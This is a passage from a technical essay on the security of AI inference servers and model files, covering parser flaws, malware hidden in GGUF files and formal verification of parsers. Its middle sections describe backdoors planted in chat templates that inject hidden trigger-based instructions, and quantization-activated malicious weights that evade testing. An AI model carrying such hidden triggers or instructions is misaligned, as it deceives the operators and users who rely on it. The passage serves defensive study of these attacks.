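llama.cpp has an optional RPC server, which lets one machine use the processors of another to run a model. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, describes its messages. Each starts with a one-byte command and an eight-byte size, and the body is usually a C structure copied onto the network as it stands. The server checked the size of fixed-length messages but trusted the declared size of the others, so a client could make it try to reserve an enormous amount of memory.

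The structure for a tensor has fields for its element type, its dimensions, the operation that produces it and the address of its data in the server's memory. Many of these fields have caused flaws. OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) describes an unchecked element type that could make the server read past the end of a table. OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024) describes how the data address let a client read any part of the server's memory. A single release fixed both flaws in 2024.

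NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* reports that the server skipped all bounds checks if the field identifying a tensor's buffer was zero. The developers fixed this in build b8492, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) states that the fix did not cover the fields for the operation and its parameters. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes crafted dimensions that make an internal check fail. The project's issue tracker automatically closed the reports of these last two flaws after a period without a response.

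The latest flaw, CVE-2026-137567, is another skipped check. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server did not check bounds when a client asked it to copy data into a tensor with no elements. *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that the client could then write to any address on the heap. The security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November 2026, two days after build b12658 fixed it.

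The code probably skipped the check for empty tensors because they take up no memory, but the amount of data to copy presumably came from the source tensor rather than the destination. A correct specification would require both tensors to have the same size and would check the destination's address even if the destination were empty. F\* or Verus would not accept the copying code without a proof that every write stays inside a buffer, and skipping the check for empty tensors would have made that proof fail.

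The server has no authentication, which would have kept strangers out. The project's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns users never to run it on an open network.

### A tensor message without pickle

A replacement for these messages can be simple. The CDDL schema below describes a tensor by its name, type, shape and contents. The contents may be in the message or in memory that the sender and receiver share.

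```
tensor = {
  1: tstr .size (1..64),   ; name
  2: 0..2,                 ; type: 0 = F32, 1 = F16, 2 = BF16
  3: [0*4 dimension],      ; shape, with at most four dimensions
  4: bstr / region         ; the bytes, or where to find them
}
dimension = 0..4294967295
region = [buffer: uint, offset: uint, length: uint]
```

The closed list of types rules out the first of the 2024 flaws. The message contains a buffer number and a position inside that buffer, but no field for a memory address. CBOR marks byte strings and lists differently, so the two alternatives for the contents satisfy EverCDDL's rule that alternatives must not overlap.

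For a tensor called w with 2 rows and 3 columns of four-byte numbers, the message consists of 13 bytes of metadata and 24 bytes of contents:

| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A4 | map with four entries |
| 01 61 77 | name: "w" |
| 02 00 | type: F32 |
| 03 82 02 03 | shape: [2, 3] |
| 04 58 18 | contents: the next 24 bytes |

CDDL cannot express how the shape and the length of the contents must be related. If w is the number of bytes per element and n is the length, the condition is:

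n = w × d₁ × … × dₖ

In the example, 4 × 2 × 3 is 24. A developer would have to write this check as a short function that runs after the parser and prove it correct in F\* or Verus. 3D could include the condition in the format description, as in the GGUF sketch, but 3D lacks serializers.

As with safetensors, the product must not wrap around. GitHub's *GHSA-96jg-mvhq-q7q7* describes such an error in llama.cpp's calculation of tensor sizes. In its example, one dimension is 2⁴² + 1. The calculation multiplies 2⁴² by a stride of 2²² and gets zero in 64 bits, so the program reserves about four megabytes for a tensor that would need exabytes. The schema above excludes this dimension because it does not fit in 32 bits, but the product of four smaller dimensions could still overflow.

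### What the receiver must check for itself

A message can pass all these checks and still be wrong for the machine that receives it. The receiver has to compare it with information that the message does not contain:

| Field | Checks within the message | Checks against the receiver's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 to 64 bytes | the receiver expects this tensor now and does not have it yet |
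| Type | on the list | matches the model's configuration |
| Shape | at most four dimensions; agrees with the length | matches the model's configuration |
| Bytes in the message | length agrees with type and shape | enough memory is free |
| Region | length agrees with type and shape | the buffer exists, this sender may use it, and the region lies inside it |

A region of n bytes lies inside a buffer of S bytes if n is at most S and the region's offset is at most S − n. The receiver should apply this check to empty tensors too.

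When a client asked for a buffer, the original RPC server replied with the buffer's memory address and expected the client to send it back in later messages. Revealing these addresses helps an attacker exploit other flaws. Rohlf proposed giving the client a random number instead, which the server would look up in its own table of buffers.

Rohlf also fuzzed the server, which llama.cpp's existing fuzzers did not cover. The server crashed almost at once because commands that arrived in the wrong order referred to buffers that did not exist, even though each message could be valid on its own. A proof about the parser would not have covered the order of commands, so a developer would need to separately specify which commands the server accepts in each state.

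If the receiver frees a buffer while another part of the program is still reading from it, the result is a use-after-free error like the one Microsoft disclosed in its virtual switch. The contents of a shared memory region may also change after the receiver checks them, as with a mapped checkpoint file. The receiver can leave an ordinary tensor there, but it would have to copy the positions of a sparse tensor into private memory before checking them. An HMAC on the message does not protect the contents of a shared region either, unless the sender includes them in the calculation.

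### Would it be fast enough?

The computation needed to validate such a message depends on its metadata. A tensor of 32,768 by 32,768 four-byte numbers takes up four gigabytes, but a message that gives its region in shared memory is only 27 bytes long if the name has one letter. Even when the message includes the tensor's contents, a CBOR validator can check their length and skip over them. The machines still have to transfer those bytes, with or without a verified parser.

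If a tensor message took about 3 microseconds, as EverCDDL's small test record did, one processor core could handle about 300,000 per second. In SGLang's tests, ordinary pickle took from 0.2 microseconds for a tiny message to 11 microseconds for a list of 1,000 integers. The measurements used different machines and data, so they show only that the times are of a similar size. zwang86 compares these times with network round trips of about a millisecond and model computations lasting milliseconds to seconds.

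Sparse tensors are an exception because the parser has to check the position of every value. Embeddings in JSON requests are also slow to parse. JSON has no type for raw bytes, so vLLM's clients write embeddings in base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes. An embedding for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 two-byte numbers each takes up 8.2 megabytes, or 10.9 in base64, and a JSON parser has to examine every character to find the closing quotation mark. A verified parser several times slower than the current one might cause a noticeable delay here. A binary request format would avoid most of this work.

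### Images, audio and video

A parser for a tensor message can ignore the contents, but an image decoder has to process every byte. In a JPEG file, the compressed data is a stream of codes of varying bit length. The decoder has to decode each code to find where it ends, and then calculates the pixels from the results. Video is harder still, because a frame can refer to parts of earlier frames.

Writing the specification would also be a large task. The specification would have to define both which files are valid and which picture each one represents, and an inference server may accept dozens of image, audio and video formats. Ordinary decoders often decode slightly damaged files, so a strict one would reject some pictures that clients expect to work. Decoders also have to be fast, so developers often write their inner loops by hand for particular processors, which makes the code harder to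 verify.

Proving memory safety alone is more realistic. Google's Wuffs is a programming language for decoding untrusted files, and its library includes decoders for PNG, GIF and JPEG images. Its compiler rejects a program unless it can prove that no array access goes out of bounds and no calculation overflows. These proofs rule out the errors that let an attacker take over a server, but they do not show that a decoder produces the right picture.

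SGLang has taken a step in this direction. Its settings include a Rust thread pool, with up to eight threads by default, that decodes and resizes media before the model processes them. Rust's guarantees would not cover any C library that this code calls.

Memory-safe decoders can still run out of memory. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that attackers could exhaust the memory of a vLLM server through its support for Nemotron-VL, a model that processes images. A small verified parser could help protect against oversized images by checking their dimensions before the decoder starts. A PNG file stores its width and height at fixed positions, so a parser could reject a picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, which would need 7.5 gigabytes at three bytes per pixel. The decoder should then use the dimensions the parser returned, since it might get different ones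 if it read the header itself.

An operator who needs image formats that have no memory-safe decoder can run an ordinary decoder in a separate process with no network access and limited memory. The process would return the pixels in a message like the tensor above, which a verified parser in the server would check. An attacker who took over the decoder could send the server false pixels, but anyone who uploads an image already chooses its pixels. The process should handle only one client's files at a time, because otherwise the attacker could also read or change other clients' images.

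## Which attacks get past a correct parser?

A correct parser accepts every input that its specification allows, and some of those inputs are harmful. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC published six flaws in the inference server SGLang in a single note, VU#281278. They are a useful first sample for judging how often such inputs matter, because nobody selected them to make a point about parsing. One researcher, Apoorv Dayal, had reported all six, and no patch was available at the time.

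| Flaw | What goes wrong | Type | Would a data-only format with a verified parser have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | a client sends extra weights as a pickle that gets past SGLang's filter | unsafe deserialization | yes |
| CVE-2026-15976 | the server falls back to unrestricted pickle when it loads new weights from a Hugging Face repository | unsafe deserialization | yes, if the fallback is removed too |
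| CVE-2026-15971 | an optional subsystem called the dumper lets an attacker run code | code injection | no |
| CVE-2026-15974 | the server opens any web address or local file that a client names as an image | server-side request forgery | no |
| CVE-2026-15977 | a status page returns the server's API keys | leaked credentials | no |
| CVE-2026-15978 | two unprotected addresses let a stranger copy all the model's weights | missing authentication | no |

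Two of the six attacks get past a correct parser. In CVE-2026-15969, the attacker bypasses SafeUnpickler, which blocks a list of known dangerous functions. An SGLang reviewer had predicted much the same thing in March. For CVE-2026-15976, a verified checkpoint parser would have helped only if the developers had also deleted the fallback.

The dumper flaw also lets an attacker run code, but it has a different cause. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15971* (2026) classes it as eval injection, in which a program runs text from an attacker as code. A verified JSON parser would correctly return that text as a string, and the server would then run it.

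In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker can't send directly. In many clouds, a machine can fetch its own credentials from an internal web address that outsiders can't reach. A specification could require image links to begin with "https://", which would stop the server from reading local files. But a parser can't determine from the request's bytes where a link leads, because that depends on the domain name system (DNS). The server has to look up the name, check the resulting address and then connect to that same address. If it looks up the name again, the attacker can change the address between the two lookups.

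The keys leaked through the server's output, and a verified serializer would have written them out faithfully. A response schema with no field for keys would have prevented the leak, but a developer who thought of that would probably have removed the keys anyway. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) classes the flaw behind the stolen weights as missing authentication. The attacker's requests can be valid, and the server carries them out without checking who sent them.

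One researcher found all six flaws, so they reflect what that researcher looked for as much as they reflect SGLang. CERT/CC had published seven other SGLang flaws since March, and five of those were unsafe deserialization, including two of the three in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). In total, seven of the thirteen flaws were unsafe deserialization. One of those seven is the option that lets clients send their own functions, which a data-only format would have removed.

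Other projects rely less on pickle. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories about software that uses language models. Unsafe deserialization appeared 22 times, in about 7% of the advisories if none is counted twice, and code injection appeared 24 times. The study found no type of weakness unique to language models. Many of these programs never load a checkpoint, so the figure for inference servers is probably higher than 7%, but SGLang's share of about half is unlikely to be typical.

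### Programs hidden after the weights

Attackers have also put harmful content into model files that load without error. On 26 November 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two sources, with 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so fewer users may have been affected than the title suggests. The scan could find only the tricks it looked for, so five is a minimum.

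Two of the models came from a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k. In each file, the last tensor was followed by a Windows program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the byte ranges that the header points to, so it ignored the added program. One file had half a megabyte of filler after the program, to defeat scanners that check only the end of a file. The other held a compressed copy with no recognisable signature.

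A GGUF specification for the whole file would reject both, but it is easy to write one that doesn't. The 3D sketch in the section on model files requires every tensor to lie inside the data and never requires the tensors to fill it, so it would have accepted them. The missing condition compares the end of the farthest tensor, E, with the length of the data, D:

0 ≤ D − E < 32

Here 32 is the default alignment, which leaves room only for padding. The same limit has to apply to the gaps between tensors, or the attacker could put the program there. Both checks need only sizes, so the validator still doesn't have to read the weights. The safetensors library already rejects files with extra data, as a result of the 2023 review.

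This would remove the easiest hiding place but leave others. An attacker could store the program as an additional tensor, since any bytes are valid weights, and a parser would detect it only if it had a list of the tensors the model should contain. Düzgün also cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's existing weights, which such a list would not reveal.

The hidden program does nothing until somebody runs it. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both models' chat templates to include an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user pasted that line into a terminal and ran it, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The templates were valid text in the right metadata field, so a verified GGUF parser would have accepted them.

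### Chat templates that run code

A hostile template can attack the server itself or the model. CVE-2026-5760, another SGLang flaw, exposed the server through a function that sorts documents by relevance to a query. According to CERT/CC, SGLang took the chat template from the model file and rendered it with Jinja's ordinary engine, which does not restrict what a template can access. An attacker could publish a GGUF file with a crafted template, and once someone loaded it, the next sorting request would run the attacker's Python code on the server.

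This type of attack, called template injection, works because Jinja templates can read the attributes of Python objects. Even a string is an object with a class, and an attacker can follow attributes from that class to functions that run commands. The Hacker News (2026) lists two earlier cases, one in a Python package for llama.cpp and one in vLLM.

CERT/CC recommends Jinja's sandboxed engine, which blocks access to the dangerous attributes. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so the project has probably fixed the flaw, although its developers did not respond to CERT/CC.

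A template language that cannot run code would be a stronger remedy. It would have only fixed text, the messages, conditions, and loops over the messages. A template could not refer to a Python object, so there would be no sandbox to escape from. Each template would be a function from a conversation to a text, and every loop would end because a conversation has finitely many messages. Somebody could specify such a language and prove its renderer correct. C++ programs such as llama.cpp already come close, since they render templates in a restricted engine without Python.

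### Templates that give the model orders

The templates that Malspark found didn't need to run code. They added instructions to the text that the model reads, which users never see in the chat window. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe this attack precisely. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ a trigger phrase and π the attacker's instructions. The altered template T′ is:

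T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. It needs only a condition and some fixed text, so it would work just as well in the harmless language described above.

Fogel and colleagues tested such templates on 18 models in four inference programs. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Answers to questions without the trigger were as good as before. They also attacked models working as agents that can use tools such as email. In one benchmark, the attacker's goal succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded in at most 0.8% of cases.

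Defences designed for hostile text in emails and web pages had almost no effect, because the template puts its instructions where the operator's own would go. One defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B in a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned files the researchers uploaded.

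A stricter template language could leave out tests on message content, which would rule out trigger phrases. But Mir2k's templates added their instruction to every conversation, so they needed no trigger. Fogel and colleagues oppose restricting templates because models rely on these features, for example to call tools. They would rather control who writes templates and where they come from.

The simplest check is to compare a downloaded file's template with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work at scale, because many organisations customise their templates and every change would raise an alarm. The objection is weaker for a single company, which can compare the file before making its own changes. Reviewers could also read the popular templates, since the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 had only 3,130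 distinct templates. A company would have to repeat the comparison for each new version of a file, because uploaders can change templates later, as Mir2k did days after uploading its models with harmless ones.

The server could also check the text that a template produces. It could remove the users' messages and any approved markers and system instructions, and refuse the request if anything is left. A short verified function could do this, but it would have to run on every request, because a template with a trigger behaves normally in tests.

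### Code that comes with the model

Developers of new types of model often rely on trust_remote_code, a setting that users turn on to let the loader run Python files from the model's repository. The weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them, and the loader's library may not include that code yet. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came with its own configuration class in Python.

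*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in 4.65% of repositories on the Chinese site ModelScope. The study also ran four security scanners on the repositories, including PickleScan and ModelScan. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because these tools mainly examine serialized model files. A verified Python parser would do no better, since malicious code is usually valid Python.

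An operator who refuses all custom code still relies on the library to enforce that refusal. On 27 July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, that let a repository run code without consent. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them to a check that ran at a different point from where the code was loaded.

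In CVE-2026-44827, the user had not asked for any custom code, so the variable for its name held Python's value None. The loader turned this into the file name "None.py" and looked for that file in the repository. The check did not account for this file, so an attacker could get past it by supplying one. In CVE-2026-45804, the library downloaded the configuration once for the check and again for loading. An attacker who changed it in the 0.3 seconds between the downloads could insert code after the check. This is a double fetch over the internet, with the same remedy as in Hyper-V. CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants, one of which skipped the check for files already on the user's disk.

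Hugging Face had fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The flaws could have existed even if the library parsed both copies of the configuration correctly. Developers could prove that no downloaded code runs without consent, but the proof would have to cover the whole loader, not just the parser.

Transformers, Hugging Face's main library, had a milder problem of the same kind. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes CVE-2026-80047, in which the library saved one type of Python file from a repository before asking for consent. If the user declined, the library did not run the file but left it in its cache, where a later load that the user trusted might use it. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the note on 1 September.

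### Poisoned weights

An attacker who can train a model doesn't need a template or a Python file, because the harm can be in the weights of an ordinary checkpoint. The validity conditions for safetensors cover only the names, types, shapes and positions of tensors. If someone replaces every weight with another number of the same type, the file is still valid and the parser must accept it. No one can fix this by adding a condition, because no known formula distinguishes the weights of a harmful model from those of a harmless one.

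Testing the model's behaviour can help, but only if the tests use the version that people run. Most people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, in which each weight is rounded to save space. If a block of weights has a scale of 0.1, for example, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 are both stored as the code 3 and read back as 0.3. An attacker can therefore move either weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without changing the quantized model.

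*Mind the Gap* uses this freedom for an attack. It trains malicious models and then adjusts their weights within such limits until the full-precision versions appear harmless. Quantizing them to GGUF brings the malicious behaviour back. The attack worked on three language models and nine GGUF types, and the difference between the two versions reached 88.7% for insecure code. A company that tested only the full-precision model could therefore deploy the quantized one without detecting the malicious behaviour.

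### What signatures add

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. This would expose a model that someone altered on a mirror site or in a cache. It does not protect against a malicious publisher or an attacker who has stolen a publisher's key.

The signature also has to cover the right files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, so an attacker can change the templates and metadata. Signing the entire release and checking the signature before use blocked the attack in that paper, but open model sites rarely do this. Checking is less common than signing. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators have to set up the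 check themselves when a server downloads a model.

Quantized models cause a further problem, because the person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature covers the original weights and can't be used to check the quantized copy. The quantizer can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it, and a dishonest quantizer could sign a tampered copy.

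To connect a quantized file to its signed original, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the results bit for bit. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded everything a third party would need to repeat the quantization, and all lacked details of the software build that did it.

These details matter because processors round differently. Some calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 + 0.044 is 1.254, which rounds to 1.3. Rounding 1.21 to 1.2 before adding gives 1.244, which rounds to 1.2. A difference like this can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and with it the stored codes, so two honest people can quantize the same model and get different files.

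The problem looks solvable. Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one of eight files from four repositories using the published information. After they supplied the missing build setting and each tensor's precision, seven of the eight matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. One compiler setting made the results agree across the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. They propose that quantizers sign a list of everything they used, including the chat template, so anyone can repeat the work.

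Even if repeating the quantization produced an exact match, it would not expose the attack in *Mind the Gap*. The quantizer works correctly, so it produces the same malicious model again.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters of verification can reply that parsers were never meant to judge content. Bratus and colleagues used the DAO to make this point, and Swamy and colleagues said explicitly that their proofs do not extend beyond the parser. On this view, a verified parser is useful because it removes one class of flaw completely and lets defenders concentrate on the rest. Hyper-V gives this some support, since Microsoft's fuzzing teams had to turn to the code behind the parsers.

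The reply is weaker for SGLang, where defenders have more urgent work. Requiring a key for every address on the server would take much less effort than a proof, and it would protect the weights from strangers.

A better argument for correct parsing is that the other defences depend on it. GGUF does not require metadata keys to be unique, so a file could contain two chat templates. If the tool that compares templates reads the first and the inference server uses the second, the approved template never runs. A signature would not reveal this, because both programs read the same signed bytes. If both programs used a parser that rejects duplicate keys, the model would receive the template that the reviewer approved.

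## Who would write the specifications, and how could they be wrong?

When two programs read different chat templates from the same file, only a specification can settle which program is wrong. Writing one can be slow. Ramananandro estimates in *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* that specifying Hyper-V's network messages took about one person-year. The result was some 5,000 lines of 3D, or about 20 lines per working day, because the engineers also had to learn 3D, read documents and old code, write tests, and make the rules strict enough for security without breaking software that already worked. Swamy and colleagues call this work "specification engineering and discovery".

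Model formats need the same kind of discovery. The GGUF document does not specify whether a metadata key may appear twice, so an engineer would have to check how each existing loader handles a repeated key and then choose a rule. Each new compression scheme also adds an element type that the specification must describe. Some existing files also break rules that seemed sensible, as Hugging Face learned when it briefly prohibited empty tensors. If a new rule rejected one in a thousand of the GGUF files on Hugging Face, about 1,800 files would stop loading, and someone would have to work out whether the files or the rule were wrong.

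The people who maintain a format are best placed to write its specification, because they know what they meant and can change the document and the main loader together when the specification exposes a gap. An outside team would have to guess what was meant. But few maintainers know F\* or Verus, so they would probably need help from verification specialists, much as Microsoft's network engineers worked with the designers of 3D. Whoever later adds an element type would also have to update the specification.

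### Too loose or too strict

If a specification is too loose, the proof guarantees that the parser accepts bad files too. Even the designers of 3D have made this mistake. EverParse's public repository contains sample specifications for seven network protocols, and *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in three of them. The UDP specification lacked a condition on the length field. The ICMP and VXLAN specifications each had a field that was too short, which makes a parser read everything after that field from the wrong place. EverParse could not detect these errors because its proofs only connect the C code to the specification.

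A specification can also look complete to an expert and still permit a useless program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every common element. A checkpoint specification could fail in the same way if it required every tensor the parser returns to be in the file, but didn't require the parser to return every tensor in the file.

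Strictness errors often come from a slip in logic. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits tests of AI-written verified code and identifies 80 flawed reference specifications. In 48 of them, the author had expressed the rule incorrectly in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a GGUF specification should require that if a file sets its own alignment, the alignment is a multiple of 8. With "and", the rule requires every file to set its own alignment, so the parser rejects all files that use the default.

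Developers would find that mistake as soon as they tried an ordinary file. A specification that is too loose is harder to notice, because users complain when a file won't load but not when a malicious one loads. Testing on a large collection of real models is therefore much better at finding specifications that are too strict than ones that are too loose.

### What the proof takes for granted

A proof also depends on the tools that check it and turn it into a running program. For EverParse, this trusted computing base has five main parts:

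| Part | Job | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| 3D front end | translates the engineer's text into F\* | turn "at most" into "less than", so that the proofs describe the wrong format |
| F\* | checks the proofs | accept a false proof |
| Z3 | solves the conditions that F\* passes to it | report that no counterexample exists when one does |
| KaRaMeL | translates the proved program into C | produce C that behaves differently |
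| C compiler | translates C into machine code | drop or alter a check |

The best evidence on how often these tools fail comes from HACL\*, a cryptographic library that KaRaMeL also translates from F\* to C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that HACL\* has been used for nine years, including in Firefox and Linux, and contains 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C, for example in code that handles byte order on machines the project had not tested. Bhargavan helped build HACL\*, but outsiders have had years to examine the code. The errors found so far suggest that an engineer should worry more about the specification and the supporting code than about Z3.

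Proof tools do have flaws, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean. When a program requested a one-byte piece of text at an enormous position, Lean's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof could combine the two results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs. The proof worked only with an option that makes Lean accept results from compiled code, and Lean lists that assumption when a reviewer asks for it. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

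Translation tools can also introduce errors. Some projects use a tool called hax to translate ordinary Rust into F\* for the proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) identifies three classes of difference between the Rust source and the translation. A proof can therefore hold for the F\* version but not for the Rust program that people run.

The code that calls the parser can also introduce errors. A validator from 3D returns a result code, but C doesn't force the caller to check it. Vest is safer here because its Rust parsers return a value only if they succeed. Windows code often treats validated bytes as a C structure, which works only if the C compiler lays out the fields exactly as the 3D specification does. EverParse adds checks that stop the C code from compiling if the layouts differ. It can't stop a caller from rereading the raw bytes in shared memory after validation.

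A proof covers only the program it was written for, so a malware scanner with its own parser may still read the same GGUF file differently from the verified parser.

### Bugs found around verified code

Researchers have searched verified software for bugs several times, and have usually found them where it meets unverified code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several machines. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most came from false assumptions at the boundary with unverified code.

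lean-zip, a case from April 2026, is closer to file parsing. AI agents wrote this library for compressed files and proved it correct in Lean. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), this took about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months. One of the library's main theorems is a value round trip, meaning that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original.

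*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent was told to attack lean-zip after its proofs and documentation had been removed. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million executions. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs in nearby code.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the ZIP archive around the compressed data, about which nobody had proved anything. This code tried to allocate as much memory as the archive's header declared without checking that size against the length of the file, so a 156-byte archive that declared several exabytes crashed the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the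 sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could then write past the end of them.

Both bugs are unchecked lengths, a kind of error that verified parsers rule out. Proving the round-trip theorem couldn't have revealed either bug, because the theorem covers only data that the library itself compressed, and an attacker writes the file by hand. For the same reason, anyone who verifies a checkpoint loader should start with the header.

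Specifications and proofs can contain errors too. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some data. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a false proof about serialization. Bhargavan, whose company develops libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi submitted the paper that month and had revised it many times by June, so Bhargavan may not have seen all four. Kobeissi and Bhargavan may also be counting different things, because a mistake in a specification doesn't always make the running code wrong.

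### 3DGen and AutoParse

Fakhoury and colleagues tried to make specifications less work for people by having AI write them. Their tool, 3DGen, uses three agents that run on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. One agent reads the internet standard for a protocol, another writes the 3D specification, and the third runs EverParse and the tests, then reports the results. If EverParse rejects the specification, or the generated parser wrongly accepts or rejects a test packet, the agents revise the specification and try again.

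Most of the test packets come from 3DTestGen, EverParse's Z3-based test generator, which produces valid and invalid packets until they cover each branch of the format. It can also compare two specifications. If Z3 proves that no packet is valid under one and invalid under the other, the two describe the same set of valid inputs. But someone still has to decide which test packets should be valid, and the researchers used Wireshark, a popular program for inspecting network traffic, to do this.

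3DGen generated specifications for 20 protocols, with five attempts at each. For nine protocols, at least one specification agreed with Wireshark on every test. For the other 11, the main obstacle was that Wireshark accepts many packets the standards forbid, because its users want to look at faulty traffic. 3DGen had at least one passing specification for all 20 protocols only after two of the researchers read the standards and corrected the test labels by hand.

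A specification could pass the tests and still be wrong. One for ARP, which matches network addresses to devices, ended with an invented field that absorbed any leftover bytes. No test packet had leftover bytes, so the specification passed. Of the seven pairs of 3DGen and expert specifications, two were equivalent. The expert's version was wrong in three, and 3DGen's was too loose in the other two, TCP and IPv4.

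The looseness arose because 3DTestGen derived its tests from an early draft of the specification, so if the draft lacked a rule, the tests were unlikely to check it. When the researchers generated tests from the expert's IPv4 specification instead, 3DGen produced an equivalent specification. This is encouraging evidence that the agents can learn a format, but it required the expert specification that they were supposed to replace.

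For GGUF, it would be dangerous to use llama.cpp's own loader, the obvious substitute for Wireshark. A version from before July 2025 might have labelled files that trigger its integer overflow as valid, and the agents would then have adjusted the specification to accept them. Fakhoury and colleagues warn against blindly matching an old program for this reason. *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (2025) describes a safer use of the old code. Its tool, PARVAL, uses a language model to extract a 3D specification from an existing C parser, compares that specification with the standard, and treats any disagreement as a possible bug to investigate.

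Even after the specification is finished, the new parser still has to be fitted into an old program. Ramananandro describes AutoParse, a project that uses agents to do this. An agent first collects the old program's checks in a single parsing function and runs the program's tests. The agents then write a 3D specification and compare the parser generated from it with that function on test inputs. Finally, they replace the function with the verified parser. Ramananandro called AutoParse "work in progress", and the comparison shows only that the old and new parsers agree on the inputs tried. If AutoParse works well, it would help with shotgun parsers like the one in LMCache.

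### Agents that write proofs

3DGen didn't have to write proofs, because EverParse proves every valid 3D specification automatically. Formats that 3D can't express, such as JSON headers, would need handwritten proofs in F\* or Verus. Writing proofs is where AI has changed the most since 2024.

*Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more than 100,000 lines of F\* specifications, code and proofs for roughly 50 textbook algorithms in about a month. Swamy, one of EverParse's developers, supervised the agents without writing a line. F\*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* also reports a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, which is over 100,000 lines long and can exchange data with OpenSSL.

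*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, without changing the library's code. This took 11.4 hours and $466.99 of model use. The system started from a description of what each public function should do and a library of trusted mathematical facts, and the price does not include preparing them.

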